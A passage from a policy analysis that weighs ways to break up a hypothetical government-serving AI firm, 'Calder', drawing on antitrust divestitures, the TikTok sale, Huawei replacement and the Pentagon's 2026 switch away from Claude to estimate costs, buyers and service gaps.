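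The pipelines were easy to separate because each already belonged to its own companies. The Belgian group Fluxys agreed to buy the German and Swiss stakes, according to Enerdata. The settlement barred ENI from extending or renewing its transport contracts on the pipelines from December 2009 until the sales closed, with narrow exceptions, according to a summary in the Official Journal of the European Union (2010). Without that rule, ENI could have booked the capacity for years ahead and sold pipelines that rivals could not use.

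When Eni completed the sale of TAG in December 2011, it announced that its existing ship-or-pay contracts, under which it paid for space whether or not it used it, would remain in place (Eni, 2011). A later evaluation for the Commission found that long-term bookings like these had limited the effect on competition. According to the OECD, the evaluation suggested that adding behavioural rules to the sale might have worked better.

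Calder would probably have the same problem. A training run needs thousands of chips at once, so Calder Models would want to book capacity years ahead, and Calder Cloud's lenders would like the guaranteed income. If Calder Models booked most of the accredited regions as well, a rival's model could not run there, even though Calder Cloud no longer had any reason to exclude it. A decree could avoid this by limiting the accredited capacity Calder Models could reserve, while letting it book as much as it needed in ordinary data centres for training.

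### Separating the model from the applications

In this split, Calder Agents would take the application software, its customers and the engineers posted in ministries, while Calder Models would keep the cloud and the laboratory. Calder Agents would still need access to a model, and Calder Models would still need to learn how its model fails in real use. The posted engineers know those failures best, but they would lose their easy access to the researchers who trained the model.

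Two recent economic models help to predict whether customers would gain. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, studies a company that sells access to its model while competing with the applications its customers build on it. It can favour its own application by giving rivals slower responses, tighter limits on how much text they can submit, or fewer features. Besanson finds that it does so when

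α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the company gains by favouring itself. It depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model service (α), the company's profit margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (S) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the income the company loses when worse service drives rivals away. It depends on the access fee (p), the chance that a rival builds on the company's service (ρ), how strongly that chance responds to service quality (η) and the quality of service rivals receive (q).

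Suppose that the model service accounts for half of an application's quality, the margin is 2, and the company's application has half the market while each rival has a tenth. The left side is then 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. If the fee is 0.3, the chance 0.9, the responsiveness 0.5 and the rivals' quality 0.6, the right side is 0.225, so the company gives its own application better service. If rivals responded twice as strongly to bad service, the right side would be 0.45 and the company would have no reason to favour its own application.

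A split would make the left side zero, because Calder Models would no longer sell an application. That would help a ministry using another company's software that ran on Calder's model, as Palantir's Maven system once ran on Claude.

Besanson also describes favouritism in who gets the best model, citing Anthropic, which in April 2026 released Claude Opus 4.7 while limiting a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners. A company may limit a model for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Separation would remove one commercial reason, but a model maker with no applications could still favour the partners who paid most.

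Besanson proposes conduct rules rather than a breakup. The rules would require equal service quality, transparency about how assistants route requests, non-discriminatory terms and openness about who gets restricted models. The paper's mathematical analysis covers only one provider. Besanson notes that software for switching between providers weakens the incentive to discriminate, so a ministry that can already change models easily would gain less from a breakup.

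Xu and colleagues study what integration adds. In their model, a developer sells access to its AI model to a deployer, which adapts it for users. In the first period, the developer sets its licence fee and decides how openly to share tools and information. As people use the application, the deployer learns to adapt that developer's AI model more cheaply. In the second period, a rival developer arrives, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

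If the developer and the deployer merge, the licence fee between them disappears. The deployer then adapts the model more and learns more from doing so. But it is also committed to that model and may miss a rival that would have been cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the merger makes users better off when the deployer learns a great deal that applies only to that model, and can make them worse off when it learns little.

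A split would tend to do the opposite. A ministry whose agents Calder had tuned closely to its own model for years might well be worse off, while one with simpler agents might gain from being able to change models. But Xu and colleagues compare firms that were merged or separate from the start. If Calder were divided after several years, its agents business would keep what it had already learned and be free to change models. A late split would therefore probably harm users less than Xu and colleagues' analysis implies.

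The model also suggests how Calder Models might treat its former sibling:

- If Calder Agents had learned little that was specific to Calder's model, Calder Models would share its tools freely and charge a high fee until the customer left.
- If the specific learning mattered more, it would keep the high fee but share less, to make leaving harder.
- If the learning mattered a great deal, it would cut the fee to encourage use, because a customer with that much experience would probably stay.

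Xu and colleagues find that a court order to stop a firm like Calder Models from holding back its tools can backfire if it requires the firm to share everything. If full openness makes the rival so attractive that Calder Models cannot keep the customer, it has no reason to offer a low fee and raises it. The customer may then adapt the model less, and users can lose overall. The problem can disappear when the customer can take its experience to another model, which is another reason for a ministry to keep its own prompts and test results.

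### Separating government business from commercial business

This split looks the most convenient for a state that depends on the firm. Calder Government would get the accredited regions, the classified contracts, the cleared engineers and a copy of the model weights. A court could then order any remedy for the commercial business without affecting any ministry's systems.

But Calder Government would be the weakest successor. It would have no training cluster and would probably earn too little to build one. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four model makers were capped at $200 million each, far less than a frontier laboratory spends. As its model aged, Calder Government would have to buy the next one from Calder's commercial side. The ministry would then depend on both companies but deal with the more important one only through a middleman. The commercial side would lose little besides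 some contracts.

The video app TikTok is the closest case of separating a sensitive national business from a global software company. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American service or face a ban. Officials feared that China could obtain Americans' data or use the app's recommendation algorithm to influence politics. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), and the first deadline passed two days later, in January 2025, without a sale. ByteDance briefly took the app offline, and President Trump then extended the deadline several times. The last extension ran from 16 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to Chain Store Age's *TikTok stays open in U.S. with new joint venture*.

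ByteDance completed a deal on that last day. A new company, TikTok USDS, stores American users' data on Oracle's cloud servers, reviews the app's code, sets the rules for content and retrains the algorithm on American data. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 per cent. ByteDance owns 19.9 per cent. According to a memo reported by Fortune (2025), affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would own another 30.1 per cent, so they and ByteDance would together own half of the company.

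ByteDance also kept its American advertising and online shopping businesses, according to *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026). It kept ownership of the algorithm too, and Beijing would have had to approve an outright sale. Trivium China (2026) found the January announcement unclear on this point, but a December memo from TikTok's chief executive said ByteDance would license the algorithm to the new company for a fee. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the fee could reach half of the new company's American profits.

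Much of this resembles Project Texas, a plan ByteDance offered in 2023. Gordon says the main difference is ownership. Congress rejected the 2023 plan as too weak and then passed a law threatening a complete ban. The law led to a change of ownership, but the old owner kept the most valuable technology.

Officials disagree about the result. In July 2026 government lawyers decided that officials could use TikTok again, although ByteDance still had its stake (Techdirt, *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, 2026). In November a House committee called TikTok to a public meeting on 15 December about China's possible influence over the algorithm. Kommersant (2026), citing The Information, adds that the company had pulled out of a similar meeting in August.

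TikTok USDS is a useful preview of Calder Government. The new company can retrain the algorithm it received, but no public evidence shows that it could build a replacement, and it presumably relies on ByteDance for major improvements. The case is a weaker guide to how courts would act, because the law was about foreign control and China could block a sale of the algorithm. An American court dividing Calder could order a full copy of the weights without China's approval, but it couldn't order a copy of the laboratory.

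The government split would work better if Calder Government did not have to rely on Calder's model. It could run the accredited regions and offer several companies' models in them, using its cleared engineers to connect those models to ministries' systems. That would make it more like Palantir than a frontier laboratory. Its own copy of the weights would then be a backup, so the copy's age would matter much less.

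### Separating an investor from the laboratory

Forcing the chip maker to sell its 30 per cent of Calder would change only who owns the shares. No data centre or engineer would move to another firm, and ministries would hardly notice. The two firms would still have reason to trade, because Calder would need chips and the chip maker would want a large customer. The chip maker might lose money on a hurried sale. Calder would lose an investor that might have paid for its next cluster, but it could buy chips more freely from the chip maker's rivals.

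The usual difficulty is preventing the old connection from surviving in another form. The chip maker could sell its shares to a fund it finances, or replace its influence as a shareholder with a long supply contract.

The ENI case shows how hard independence can be to judge. ENI sold its 89 per cent stake in TAG for about €710 million to Cassa Depositi e Prestiti (CDP), a financial institution. The Italian state controlled both ENI and CDP, and the European Commission had accepted from the start that TAG would go to a state-controlled buyer. In 2014 CDP agreed to pass its stake to Snam, Italy's gas network company, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Snam in its Acquisition of Austrian Pipeline TAG from CDP*. Snam had belonged to ENI until 2012. In a 2022 merger document, the Commission noted that CDP and the Italian finance ministry together had enough votes to choose most of ENI's board, but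 it still treated ENI as independent of CDP. That may be legally correct, but a rival gas seller would have had reason to doubt ENI's independence.

### Who could buy the parts

Most of these splits need a buyer, and the judge in Google's advertising case counted the lack of one as a reason not to order a sale. In a 2019 settlement with Brazil, the state oil company Petrobras agreed to sell eight refining units with a combined capacity of 1.1 million barrels a day (Araújo 2019, *Termo de Compromisso de Cessação de Prática*). It completed the sale of only three.

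In a filing to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, Petrobras (2024) said several obstacles had hindered the sale of its refineries. The pandemic stopped bidders from visiting the plants, and Petrobras's bank, Citibank, repeatedly found little interest in them. The same two companies made the only binding bids for the Repar and Refap refineries, but the settlement barred any buyer from owning both. Another refinery, Rnest, never received a binding bid.

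Price was also a problem. The two bids for Repar in August 2020 were 28.6 and 34.2 per cent below the lowest value Petrobras had put on it. The bidders raised their offers that December, but the better one was still 22.3 per cent below that value. A Brazilian decree prevents Petrobras from selling such assets below a minimum valuation, so Petrobras ended the sale. The better bid was only 5.5 per cent below the lowest value Citibank had calculated. ENI's settlement had a rule that would probably have prevented a sale from failing over price. If ENI could not agree a sale of TAG to a state-controlled buyer, a trustee would sell it to any suitable buyer with no minimum price, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union.

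Petrobras found a buyer for a fourth unit, Lubnor, and CADE approved the deal in June 2023. Almost half of the site belonged to the federal government and another part to the city of Fortaleza. Neither finished the paperwork for transferring its land by the November deadline, so the contract lapsed. Calder's buyers could face a similar delay, because Calder's accredited regions and its engineers' desks in ministries depend on official permission. One part of a government could win a breakup in court, and another could then prevent it by being slow to grant that permission.

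Deadlines can hurt the seller too. According to the Brazilian government (2022), Petrobras argued that bidders who knew its deadlines could stall on difficult points until it was desperate to sell, and CADE agreed to keep the dates secret.

Petrobras had reasons to stress these obstacles. After a new government took office in 2023, the energy ministry asked it to review the sales, and Petrobras stopped a second round of bidding before it was clear whether it would go better than the first. In May 2024 CADE ended the duty to sell. According to Petrobras, it must instead let CADE monitor its prices and offer oil to independent refineries on non-discriminatory terms for three years, which CADE can extend by another three. Brazil thus replaced a structural remedy with a behavioural one after five years, partly because there were too few buyers and partly because of an election.

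Calder's buyers would face restrictions that oil companies did not. To do classified work, an American company needs a facility clearance, for which an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Its senior managers need clearances too. It must also report foreign shareholdings of 5 per cent or more, so MGX's share of TikTok USDS would prompt closer scrutiny if TikTok handled classified information. Officials can accept a foreign parent that leaves sensitive decisions to American directors, as Britain's BAE Systems does with its American subsidiary, but the president can block a foreign purchase on national security grounds.

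Competition law excludes many of the companies that would pass those tests. NVIDIA had the money and ability to buy the British chip designer Arm, but Arm licenses its designs to many of NVIDIA's competitors. According to the OECD, Britain's competition authority worried that NVIDIA would restrict their access, while the government opened a separate review on national security grounds. NVIDIA eventually abandoned the purchase.

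| Possible buyer | Security | Competition | Ability to run the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle | Already runs accredited clouds | Removes a rival, least seriously if Oracle buys | Strong |
| American defence contractor | Already cleared | Little overlap | Knows the customers but has no frontier laboratory |
| American investment fund | Can qualify, but may have to disclose or limit foreign backers | Usually little overlap | Has money and would rely on Calder's managers |
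| Foreign company | Needs special arrangements and may face a ban | Depends on the company | Varies |
| The government itself | No obstacle | Leaves the state as owner and customer | Would rely on Calder's managers |
| Calder's own shareholders, through a spin-off | The new company needs its own clearance, and large foreign holders count | No overlap | Keeps existing managers but raises no money |

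A spin-off is probably the best choice for Calder Cloud, which would have regular rent, experienced managers and no need for a parent. AT&T's local companies had similar advantages. Calder Government could suit a defence contractor, because it would need customers and cleared staff more than it would need a laboratory. Calder Models would be the hardest part to place, since it would need someone to pay for several years of training, and the companies that can most easily afford that already have models.

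If Calder also served ministries abroad, those governments might have a say too. Britain, for example, can review purchases of sensitive companies under its National Security and Investment Act, so a buyer approved by the US government might still need British approval.

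## Whether the state can keep running while its supplier changes

If a court split up Calder, ministries would have to go on paying benefits and sorting intelligence reports while buyers, lawyers and security officials worked out who owned what. No government has yet done this with an AI firm. The closest case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, when officials had to replace the model in their classified systems within months, during a war.

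### Seven months to remove Claude

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024 through Palantir and Amazon's cloud. According to a source in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the Pentagon mainly used it to sift intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarising them faster than an analyst could.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused them on 26 February. The next day, on the eve of the war with Iran, Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the department later narrowed the ban to their defence work.

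On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Claude within 180 days. Her order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and applied to contractors too. Only she could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

The date by which Claude would be gone kept changing.

| When | Who | Claude gone by |
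|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies, first memo | 2 September |
| March | Contractors and users | As late as September 2027 |
| 2 April | Davies, second memo | 29 September |
| 10 September | Emil Michael, with about 90 per cent moved | End of September |
| Early October | Pentagon officials, speaking to the BBC | Already gone |

The work took a little over seven months, more than a month longer than Hegseth had allowed. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) points out that nobody has explained the delay.

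On 10 September, Michael told reporters that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago", as Vincent reported. But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's story, 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the last users worked outside Maven, but the summary describes Claude sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify targets, which is very close to what Maven does. Michael may have been describing the official switch while some units kept using the old model.

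Passing the order down took up part of the seven months. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its version of Davies's April memo, although that version was less than a page long. Its research laboratory asked contractors on 9 July to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but others may have had less than eight weeks to remove them.

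The reporting was hard because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that even compiling an accurate list can be complicated. A breakup would require the same kind of list, because a ministry can't protect a service if it doesn't know that the service depends on the firm.

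### Why it didn't take eighteen months

People who knew the approval process well gave the longest estimates. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Users inside the department gave a similar upper limit in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). They worried less about buying another model than about rebuilding the tools around Claude and getting them reapproved. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

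These estimates assumed that the approval process would stay as it was, but the Pentagon sped it up. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that people in the industry said approving an AI system for classified networks used to take 18 months or more and now took less than three months. Not every office moved that quickly. OpenAI waited almost seven months to get ChatGPT onto the unclassified GenAI.mil portal. Outsiders can't tell whether officials reviewed the new models more efficiently or less carefully.

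The department also had other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and xAI had held Pentagon contracts since July 2025, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a defence official as saying that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government uses. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing them in June, so much of the switch probably happened over the summer. The rivals had progressed more because of commercial competition than because of Pentagon planning. If the dispute had happened a year earlier, the military would probably have had no other approved model on its classified networks.

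Most of the stack also stayed in place. Palantir kept running Maven, and the first OpenAI replacements came through Amazon's cloud, according to heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. The slow part was reconnecting the systems people had built around the model.

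Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting on its own. That made it easier to replace. An agent that reads from five databases and writes to three others has eight connections for engineers to rebuild and test, so removing a model from the systems the Pentagon is building now could well take longer.

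Anthropic also went on supplying Claude while it fought the Pentagon in court. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted a "smooth transition" and did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The Pentagon could therefore miss its own deadlines without losing the service. According to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, its leaders had feared losing access once they realised how much they depended on Anthropic.

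### What the switch cost

Pentagon staff complained in March, when Reuters interviewed employees, former officials and contractors for a story that Air Force Times carried. Some employees had gone back to searching large data sets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and expected to lose agents they had built to sift data. Palantir had used Claude Code to create many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so it had to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model.

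One contractor called Claude the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Six months later, Michael called the move "great" and said Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both.

All of these people had a stake in the answer, and none of them gave error rates. They were also describing different moments, and the rival models improved between March and September. Quality probably fell at first in some offices, especially for programming, and had largely recovered by autumn on classified systems. The official who worked much faster with Claude at home was complaining about the limits of GenAI.mil, which isn't evidence about the switch on classified systems.

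Kahn worried about a less visible risk, that staff used to Claude might miss a new model's mistakes. After months of use they knew which of Claude's answers needed checking, and they might keep looking for the same errors in its replacement. She expected this risk to be highest early on, when the military was using the systems in a war.

Some agencies seem to have decided that Claude had no equal. In May the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The weapons maker Lockheed Martin, by contrast, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single model supplier, the benefit that advocates of multi-sourcing promise.

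Uncertainty about whether the ban would last slowed the move away from Claude. The technology chief at one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to move completely to another supplier or keep a quick way back, because a judge could have ordered the department to undo the ban.

### Two courts, two answers

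The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each exclusion separately. On 27 August, the day of Hegseth's original deadline, a federal judge in San Francisco set aside the designation under 10 USC 3252 and found the Pentagon's conduct retaliatory. The ruling did not bring Claude back, because the other exclusion remained in force.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold that other exclusion, which rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law in the California case. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings don't formally conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion.

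Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in the Pentagon's systems. The appeals court's majority answered that the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". It held that the law covers a company that manipulates a product in a way that could deny its function, whatever the company's motives. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained" models shutting down and causing important military operations to fail.

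Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate and deceptive sabotage, while Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatened every defence contractor (Vincent, 21 October). The court had not granted a rehearing by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

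The majority's reasoning would apply to Calder Models whoever owned it, because every company that trains a model can change how the next version behaves. If Calder kept limits on military use, the Pentagon could exclude it soon after the split, and a careful buyer would offer less for the company because of that risk. An appeal against the breakup would also give ministries the same reason to wait that Claude's users had. The Bell System breakup mostly avoided this problem because AT&T had agreed to it.

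### What a breakup would leave running

When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, it changed the model and kept almost everything else. A breakup can leave the model in place. The day after Calder Cloud became a separate company, the same model could answer the same requests on the same machines. Staff would not have to rebuild prompts or learn a new model's mistakes, so a ministry can learn little about a breakup from the complaints about Excel and lost agents. A breakup would cause problems in three other areas.

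- Accreditation: Officials approve a system partly because of who runs it, who can enter the building and which networks it connects to. They would have to examine these again, but would not need to retest a model that had not changed.
- Contracts: American law stops a company from simply handing a government contract to another one. The agency has to accept the new company, which lawyers call novation. Calder could reduce the risk by moving its contracts into a subsidiary and getting the agencies' consent while it still owned everything. Shareholders could then receive the subsidiary without another change to the contracts.
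- Staff: Some of the cleared engineers would leave. Losing five people who understand one classified system could do more damage than changing its model.

The Claude case is also weak evidence about replacing a cloud provider, since Amazon's data centres stayed in service. If a court gave Calder's accredited regions to one company and a ministry had to move its data to another, technicians would have to install new machines, copy the data and get both approved. Seven months would be a poor guide to the time needed. Telecoms is better evidence because governments there have had to replace equipment in the field.

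### Replacing Huawei

In March 2020 Congress passed a law requiring American telephone companies that received federal subsidies to remove equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and promised to pay smaller companies for replacing it. Officials feared that China could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. Most of the affected companies served rural areas, where Huawei's low prices had helped them afford to build networks.

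In September 2020 the FCC estimated the cost of the removal at about $1.8 billion, using the companies' own figures. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December and allowed larger companies to apply. By early 2022 companies had applied for $5.6 billion. The FCC eventually accepted costs of almost $5 billion, so it could pay only about 40% of them. Congress did not approve the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, nearly five years after it ordered the removal.

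The law gave each company one year to finish after its first payment, but the FCC had to extend deadlines repeatedly. Some companies couldn't afford to start. Those that started needed tower crews and new equipment, and snow shortens the building season in much of rural America. In 2024 the FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned Congress that some companies might have to shut down their networks, which would leave some areas without their only provider.

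Customers mostly kept their service through these delays because the old equipment still worked. A telephone company owns its Huawei antennas, but a ministry only rents Calder's computers, so it would need a legal right to keep using them during a delay.

The programme's lesson is more about money than technology. Congress ordered the work before anyone had a reliable list of the equipment, and for four years it provided less than half of the money needed. Britain moved more slowly. In July 2020 it gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks, so they could do some of the work as they replaced ageing equipment. This probably lowered costs, but it left equipment the government distrusted in place for years. A breakup seldom involves that trade-off, because the state usually has no objection to the old supplier's technology.

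### A timetable for Calder

Suppose a court orders Calder to separate its cloud from its model business within 18 months, the same period the Bell decree allowed. One ministry has 20 systems that use Calder's model. For 17 of them, it already has a contract for another model that security officials have approved. The other three sort intelligence on a secret network where only Calder's model is approved, and the ministry assumes that a replacement would need the old 18-month review.

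| Step | Months after the order | What the ministry should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0–3 | A list of every system that uses Calder, including through contractors |
| Second supplier | 3–6 | A contract for another model on the secret network |
| Licence and escrow | 3–6 | A right to keep using Calder's model, and a stored copy |
| Parallel running | 3–7 for 17 systems; 24–28 for the other three | Results from both models on the same tasks |
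| Accreditation | 6–18 for the successors; 6–24 for the substitute model | Approval on the secret network |
| Cutover | 18 | Contracts, staff and access rights at the right successor |
| Temporary service duties | 18–42 | Support from both successors |

The ministry should complete the inventory before setting a budget, because the inventory determines how much money it needs. The Huawei programme shows the problem with setting the budget first. The ministry should ask its contractors for the information straight away. At the Pentagon, more than four months passed between Hegseth's announcement and the research laboratory's letter of 9 July.

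The ministry needs a second supplier even though Calder's model will keep running, because a separated model company might fail, raise its prices or refuse a contract term. The licence protects the ministry only while the company is in business. Under an escrow arrangement, Calder also gives a trusted third party a copy of the model's weights and the software and instructions for running them, which the third party releases to the ministry if Calder Models goes bankrupt or stops the service. The copy would gradually become outdated, so escrow gives the ministry time to change suppliers rather than a permanent replacement.

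During parallel running, the ministry gives both models the same tasks and compares the answers. This is the best protection against the unfamiliar mistakes that worry Kahn, because staff can learn how the substitute fails while they still have the model they know. If the ministry sends 1,000 old intelligence reports to both models and their answers differ on 60, analysts can read those 60 closely and find out which model was wrong.

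Calder's successors need approval before the split, so officials should start the approval process in month 6, once Calder has decided which staff and buildings go to each successor. The two businesses should operate separately under Calder for the last few months before the split, as AT&T's did.

After the split, Calder Cloud would have to keep hosting the ministry's systems, and Calder Models would have to keep supplying and repairing the model on the old terms. These duties should end on a fixed date, because otherwise the ministry would have little reason to finish its preparations and the two companies would remain tied together.

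### How long a gap could last

A ministry loses service only if its supplier stops before a replacement is ready. The gap in service equals the time needed to prepare a replacement minus the notice the ministry receives, which is the time between learning that the service will end and losing it. If the notice is at least as long as the preparation time, there is no gap.

Suppose the inventory takes three months, a new contract takes three, and rebuilding and comparing the systems takes four, with each step starting after the previous one ends. If officials have already approved a substitute that the ministry can buy without a new contract, the switch takes seven months. Otherwise the ministry also needs a contract and an approval, and the switch takes 13 months with a three-month review or 28 months with an 18-month review. The table shows how many months the ministry would be without the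 service.

| Notice | No approved substitute, 18-month review | No approved substitute, 3-month review | Substitute already approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| 6 months | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 months | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 months | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the ministry gets no notice, it goes without service for seven months even when it has an approved substitute, and most of that time is spent rebuilding. It could cut the gap to a few weeks by keeping its inventory up to date and running the substitute regularly, but it would have to pay for two models every year.

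With the six months that Hegseth allowed, the approval process accounts for most of the difference. Shortening the review from 18 months to three saves 15 months, and having an approved substitute saves six more months. The Pentagon had shortened its reviews and already had contracts with rivals, and Claude kept working until the replacements were ready. If Anthropic had cut off access on 27 February, the military's situation would have been closer to the top row.

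A breakup can give much more notice than a dispute. Calder's ministry would have replacements for its 17 easier systems by month 7, well before the split in month 18. Replacements for the three on the secret network would not be ready until month 28, so those systems would be down for 10 months if Calder Models stopped serving them at the split. A 10-month service duty would be just long enough if nothing went wrong. The timetable sets a 24-month duty, which would end in month 42. Even if the 18-month review took 27 months, the replacements would be ready in month 37, five months before the duty ended.

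A duty does not protect the ministry if the company that owes it goes bankrupt. If Calder Models collapsed in month 20, the ministry would have to run the three systems on the stored copy for eight months. An eight-month-old model would probably be good enough, if Calder Cloud still had machines to run it and the ministry had engineers who had practised starting it.
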